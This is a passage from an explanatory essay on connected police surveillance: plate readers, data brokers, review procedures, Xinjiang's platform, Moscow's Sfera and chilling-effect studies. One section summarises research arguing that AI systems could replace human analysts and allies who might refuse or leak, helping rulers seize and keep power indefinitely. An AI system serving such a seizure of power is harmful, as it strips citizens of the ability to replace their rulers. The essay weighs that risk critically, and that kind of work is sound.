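| How many of this car's trips can we see? | 58% | 64% | 64% |
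| Which house did the driver enter? | Seldom known | Often known on streets with doorbells | The same, with a list of residents |
| Who visited this house last month? | Mostly unknown | Owners of visiting cars, and unnamed faces | The same, with phone numbers and relatives |
| Who else may have been driving? | Unknown | Sometimes a picture | A list of relatives and housemates |
| Where has this phone's user been? | Unknown | Unknown | Often known, if the file links the phone to a car |

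The new linking key triggers another review because police previously had no way to get from a phone number to a car. The test needs to include volunteers who do not own cars, because the broker's file could lead police to them through relatives or housemates.

The file would also draw more innocent people into investigations. In the earlier burglary example, two cameras on the same commuter route left five innocent drivers who fitted every clue. If the broker lists three relatives or housemates for each of them, 20 innocent people are connected to the case. If each driver's address is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, officers who visited all five drivers would have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of going to at least one wrong address.

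A reasonable finding would allow officers to look up one person at a time, with a case number, but not to load the whole file into the platform. Officers would need a warrant to search from a phone number to past movements. They could still copy a name from one system to the other, so the per-person count of days would have to cover both, and the official responsible for the platform would also need the broker's search logs.

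### Where the procedure could fail

A city cannot foresee every future link between systems, as Norfolk's experience showed, but the procedure does not require it to, because a new function triggers another review. Short retention also protects against tools that do not exist yet, since next year's software cannot analyze records that the city deleted this year. Neither new reviews nor short retention protects people whose records have already left the system. If another agency has downloaded a month of plate reads, the city cannot delete that copy or find out what happens to it.

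Vendors may refuse to explain how their products work. Test searches reduce this problem, because analysts with access to the platform can see what it can reveal without seeing its code. But staff cannot test a function or data source they do not know about, and Germany's experience with its intelligence services shows how much an assessment loses when an agency refuses to answer. A city could make disclosure a condition of the contract and refuse to connect any source whose owner won't say what it contains. A small town has less bargaining power than Seattle, but vendors still have reasons to listen. Flock, for example, announced its new safeguards in August 2026 during a wave of cancellations.

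Nobody has authority over every part of a combined system, and a city cannot regulate a data broker, a shopkeeper's camera or the next town's plate readers. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in the railway case and excused the agency from analyzing projects outside its control. But a city does control what its own police connect to and which outsiders can search its cameras, and it can review those connections without regulating the other side. Only a state or national law could apply the same limits in neighboring towns.

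Reviews may also become mere paperwork, as environmental review shows most clearly. The Council on Environmental Quality cites the Supreme Court's complaint that agencies afraid of lawsuits prepared ever longer statements. Waters cites figures showing that agencies won about 80% of the NEPA cases that reached the federal appeals courts from 2013 to 2022, yet the documents kept growing. Hacker and colleagues describe a related criticism of European rules on systemic AI risk, that they can become "risk theatre", which looks like safety but leaves the actual risk unclear. An assessor could likewise produce a table of linking keys every year without restricting what police connect.

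To avoid this, the city could attach consequences to the results. A source that failed its test would stay disconnected, and every connection would shut off on a fixed date unless the responsible official renewed it. The Computer Matching Act already sets such dates for some federal benefit programs. An expiry date would pressure police to finish the review, because they would otherwise lose access. It could also cut them off in the middle of an investigation, so the city would need a short extension for open cases, and someone outside the police department would have to check that the extensions stayed short.

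## Could connected surveillance become a catastrophic risk?

An official who can disconnect a data source protects people only as long as the government leaves that official in place. Some researchers worry about governments that would dismiss such an official. They argue that rulers with a good enough surveillance system could become almost impossible to remove.

Discussions of this danger often conflate three claims. The first is that officials use such systems to harm individuals. The second is that people who feel watched stop doing lawful things. The third and most serious is that a country loses, for decades or permanently, its ability to replace its rulers. The evidence for the first claim is already strong. Prosecutions, firings and search logs show that American officers have used plate readers to stalk people they know, although nobody knows how many have gone undetected. The other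 two claims need separate evidence.

### How surveillance could keep a government in power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, point out that even dictators depend on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders or leak them. Governments also have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader watch far more people and enforce laws selectively against opponents. In the invented city, reading every car owner's file would take 100 analysts, any of whom could go to a newspaper. A language model could replace them.

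An election or a coup can also give new leaders control of an existing surveillance platform. The political scientist David Karpa warns in *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022* that whoever holds power next could use today's systems against their opponents.

A government that can see who meets whom may be able to stop an opposition movement while it is still small. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists surveillance and lie detection among the technologies that could help people who have concentrated power make their views permanent. Davidson and colleagues write that coup leaders could replace even their closest allies with AI systems and perhaps rule indefinitely.

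*AI-Enabled Coups* gives surveillance only a supporting role. The coups it describes require AI that surpasses top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and political strategy, and most also require governments or armies to have deployed it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that better surveillance could help catch bioterrorists or a group plotting a coup. That would protect a democracy from plotters outside the government but would offer little protection from a president who controls the platform.

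### Xinjiang's platform

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, in northwestern China, shows what a government can do with joined data when nothing restrains it. Xinjiang has 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and by 2019, according to credible estimates, up to one million people were held in "political education" camps. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) examined the phone app that officials use with the platform. The organization obtained the app in early 2018, and Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it. Because the researchers had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, they could see what officials collect and report but not how the central system analyzes it.

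The platform receives data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also monitors electricity use and visits to gas stations, and officials add details such as a person's height and blood type. Police can link these records by national identity card number, so they don't need to combine weak clues as in the burglary example.

The app lists 36 types of people for special attention. They include people who have stopped using a smartphone, those who seldom use their front door, and households that use an abnormal amount of electricity. It also prompts officers to investigate when a driver is not the car's registered owner. Authorities have sent some people to the camps after the platform flagged them. Maya Wang, a Human Rights Watch researcher, called the platform "the system of systems" in BuzzFeed News' *Here's How China Uses An App To Repress Muslims*.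 The Chinese government says it is fighting terrorism, and Xinjiang has had attacks, including a market bombing in 2014. But many of the flagged behaviors have no clear connection to terrorism.

Xinjiang supports the idea that a few people could run such a system much less. Much of the platform seemed to follow simple if-then rules, and authorities had sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch residents. One official complained that colleagues' eyes were tired and red from keeping up with the work the platform required. However, the app dates from 2017, and software could now do more of this work.

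The crude rules also weaken the common reassurance that the data are too poor for effective control. Poor data are a problem for police who must prove a case in court. In Xinjiang, a wrong flag did very little harm to the authorities, but an innocent person could lose their freedom because of it.

### Does the technology prevent unrest?

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested this across China's prefectures, the level of government below the province. Police buy more face recognition after unrest, so the researchers couldn't simply compare places with more and less of it. Instead they used the weather, which makes unrest more likely on some days than others, and asked whether weather that favored unrest had less effect where police had already bought more face recognition.

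A one-standard-deviation increase in police face recognition, roughly the typical gap between a prefecture and the average, reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. An equivalent increase in both face recognition and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half, while cameras alone had no effect. This is rare statistical evidence that joined tools can do what one of them cannot do alone. Police hiring also fell in the year after a purchase, and more of the new recruits worked at desks, which supports the argument about staff.

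However, the purchases were not random. In average weather, prefectures with more of both technologies had more unrest, perhaps because police bought them where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues also caution that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. Their study suggests that the technology helps an existing autocracy dampen unrest, but it doesn't test whether the government would have fallen without it.

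### Moscow's metro

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that Moscow presented Sfera, a face recognition system in its metro, as a way to modernize the service and speed up payment. The city connected Sfera to a wider network of more than 180,000 cameras, which became a key tool for detaining protesters and journalists, according to the International Press Institute's *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*.

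Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech* cites data from OVD-Info, a Russian rights group, showing that police preventively detained at least 141 people in the metro in 2022, on national holidays or at times of strong anti-war feeling. In some cases, according to OVD-Info, police admitted that people were on the wanted list because of earlier protest charges. Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and all but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. At least 14 said officials had mentioned Sfera. Sania and colleagues write that Sfera identified all 141, which goes further than Reuters' account.

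That autumn the authorities also used face recognition to find draft evaders. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) reported seven detentions. Separately, the system mistook an activist, Yulia Zhivtsova, for a draftee. Police released her but charged her with "discrediting the Russian army". Moscow is therefore good evidence that a government can redirect a system to new targets without rebuilding it. The courts offered little protection, as Reuters found when it reviewed cases in which surveillance was used as evidence against protesters. About 90% of 153 appeals against guilty outcomes failed.

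### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues compared Sfera and the Xinjiang platform with four systems from other countries. They followed each through ten stages, from the idea through purchasing and testing to its current state. Their sources included audits, procurement notices, journalism and leaked screenshots. They looked for features that support six traits of authoritarian rule: concentrated power to coerce, weakened accountability, safeguards that exist mainly for show, control of information, repression before anyone has acted, and the exclusion of minorities.

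| System | Country | Purpose | Some of the features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock plate readers | United States | Policing | Wide data integration, vague search reasons |
| Face recognition vans | United Kingdom | Policing | Wide data integration, broad discretion for operators |
| SlimmeCheck | Netherlands | Detecting welfare fraud in Amsterdam | More wrong flags for non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Israel | Identifying military targets in Gaza | Hasty human checks, links to lethal force |
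| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | China | Policing | Wide data integration, targeting of Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Russia | Metro payment, later policing | Use of administrative records, legal exemption for police |

They found the features in both democracies and autocracies, in different combinations, though they had expected a sharp difference between the two. They also found that authoritarian practices don't require advanced AI, and they regard the risk as current. This doesn't contradict Davidson and colleagues, who are concerned with a permanent seizure of power.

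The method favors this result, though. Sania and colleagues looked only for features that help authoritarian rule and left those that restrain it for later work. They also chose systems with enough public information in English, so the six are not a representative sample. Their study shows that Flock and Sfera share some features, such as weak checks on users, but it cannot show that they are equally dangerous.

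### Does surveillance chill public life?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear someone is watching. In 2013 Edward Snowden leaked evidence of mass online surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jon Penney recalls in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era* that the leaks let him study the effect as it happened. He found that views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell afterward. Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026), in *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, review his study and later ones, including one that found fewer Google searches for sensitive terms. These comparisons can't fully rule out other causes.

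Festic and colleagues ran a six-week experiment with 827 German-speaking Swiss internet users. At each of 19 prompts, participants were randomly assigned to see or not see an account of how companies or governments collect data. When participants saw more accounts than usual, they reported feeling less comfortable searching for information, sharing opinions and disclosing personal details online. But those who saw more accounts overall were not reliably less comfortable. That doesn't rule out a lasting effect, because random assignment would have given most people similar totals, with a standard deviation of about two accounts at most.

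Some studies found no effect. After Hong Kong's national security law took effect, researchers found no direct chilling of expression, though opponents of the government feared the law more, guarded their privacy more closely and became more politically engaged. In Austria, teaching students about data collection did not significantly change their behavior.

These studies concern online activity, and Festic and colleagues measured how people said they felt, so neither shows how cameras affect protest attendance. When British police planned to use live face recognition at protests in May 2026, the campaign group Big Brother Watch predicted in *Response to the use of live facial recognition at protests* (2026) that it would put many people off expressing their views. That prediction is plausible but untested. There is moderate evidence that surveillance has a small, short-term chilling effect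 online, but weak evidence that it causes a lasting retreat from public life.

### Institutions and fragmented networks

Skeptics can point out that repression is much older than these tools. Under Mao Zedong, the Chinese government restricted people to the places where they were registered to live, and police could detain anyone who left. Human Rights Watch also notes that in democracies, courts, privacy laws, a free press and civil society groups help expose and check surveillance. In the United States, for example, reporters and prosecutors exposed many of the officers who misused plate readers, and more than 200 cities and counties have dropped Flock.

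Surveillance tools can still reduce the economic cost of sustaining repression. Mao's restrictions held back the movement of workers that a modern economy needs. Human Rights Watch argues that Xinjiang's system restores a similar degree of control but applies it to different people to different degrees, so the authorities can restrict some while letting others travel for work.

American surveillance is also divided among thousands of agencies, companies and private owners, so no president can take it over with a single order. But access to the cameras' data is less divided than control of the cameras, as the Texas deputy's search of 83,000 cameras showed. Sania and colleagues add that a fragmented network is harder to dismantle, because nobody is in charge of the whole. Fragmentation also protects people less where the federal government holds the records itself. According to Karpa, ICE can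 draw on Medicaid data about 79 million Americans.

Suppliers could provide another check. Davidson and colleagues recommend that contracts limit how governments may use AI and that military systems have more than one supplier. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed that a government may resist such limits and turn to a different supplier.

### Can a country take such a network apart?

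Karpa and his colleague Michael Rochlitz use the term "ratchet effect" for the way surveillance infrastructure can outlast the government that built it. They argue that in countries that swing between softer and harder authoritarian rule, this infrastructure can help a government tighten control and make it harder to return to democracy. Their data, however, concern public opinion. In 2022 they asked 1,000 Americans about a platform that would combine government data to identify lawbreakers. About 41% of those told it could also track political protesters approved, the lowest share in the five countries surveyed. The results help explain how such a system might win support, but they don't show whether a country could later get rid of it.

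Some parts of a connected surveillance system are easier to remove than others. A city can end a contract, and old plate reads become less useful as people move house and change cars. Biometric data remain useful much longer. Xinjiang's authorities have collected DNA, fingerprints and iris scans from all residents aged 12 to 65. A later government could delete the database but could not be sure it had found every copy.

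Of the six systems in Sania and colleagues' study, officials have formally dismantled only SlimmeCheck. Amsterdam ended it after audits found bias, and officials could cite tests showing that it performed worse than the existing method. Those tests took place during a pilot, before the city depended on the system. Sania and colleagues therefore recommend setting minimum standards before a pilot begins, so that officials have clear grounds for stopping it.

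Amsterdam could stop because its officials were free to act on bad results, and American cities canceled contracts because residents could pressure their councils. A government that already controlled the courts and elections would face no such pressure. The surveillance system would be only one of several obstacles to removing that government, and its contribution would be hard to measure.

The evidence that connected surveillance could cause a lasting loss of democratic control is weak. China and Russia were authoritarian before they built these systems, and none of these authors identifies a democracy that fell because of one. The lack of such a case is not very reassuring, though, because the technology is new. Davidson and colleagues think that countermeasures could make the risk of an AI-enabled coup very low if work on them begins early. Some precautions are worth taking even for someone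 who doubts the argument. For example, a city that deletes its license plate records after a week exposes less data in a breach and leaves less for a future government to search.
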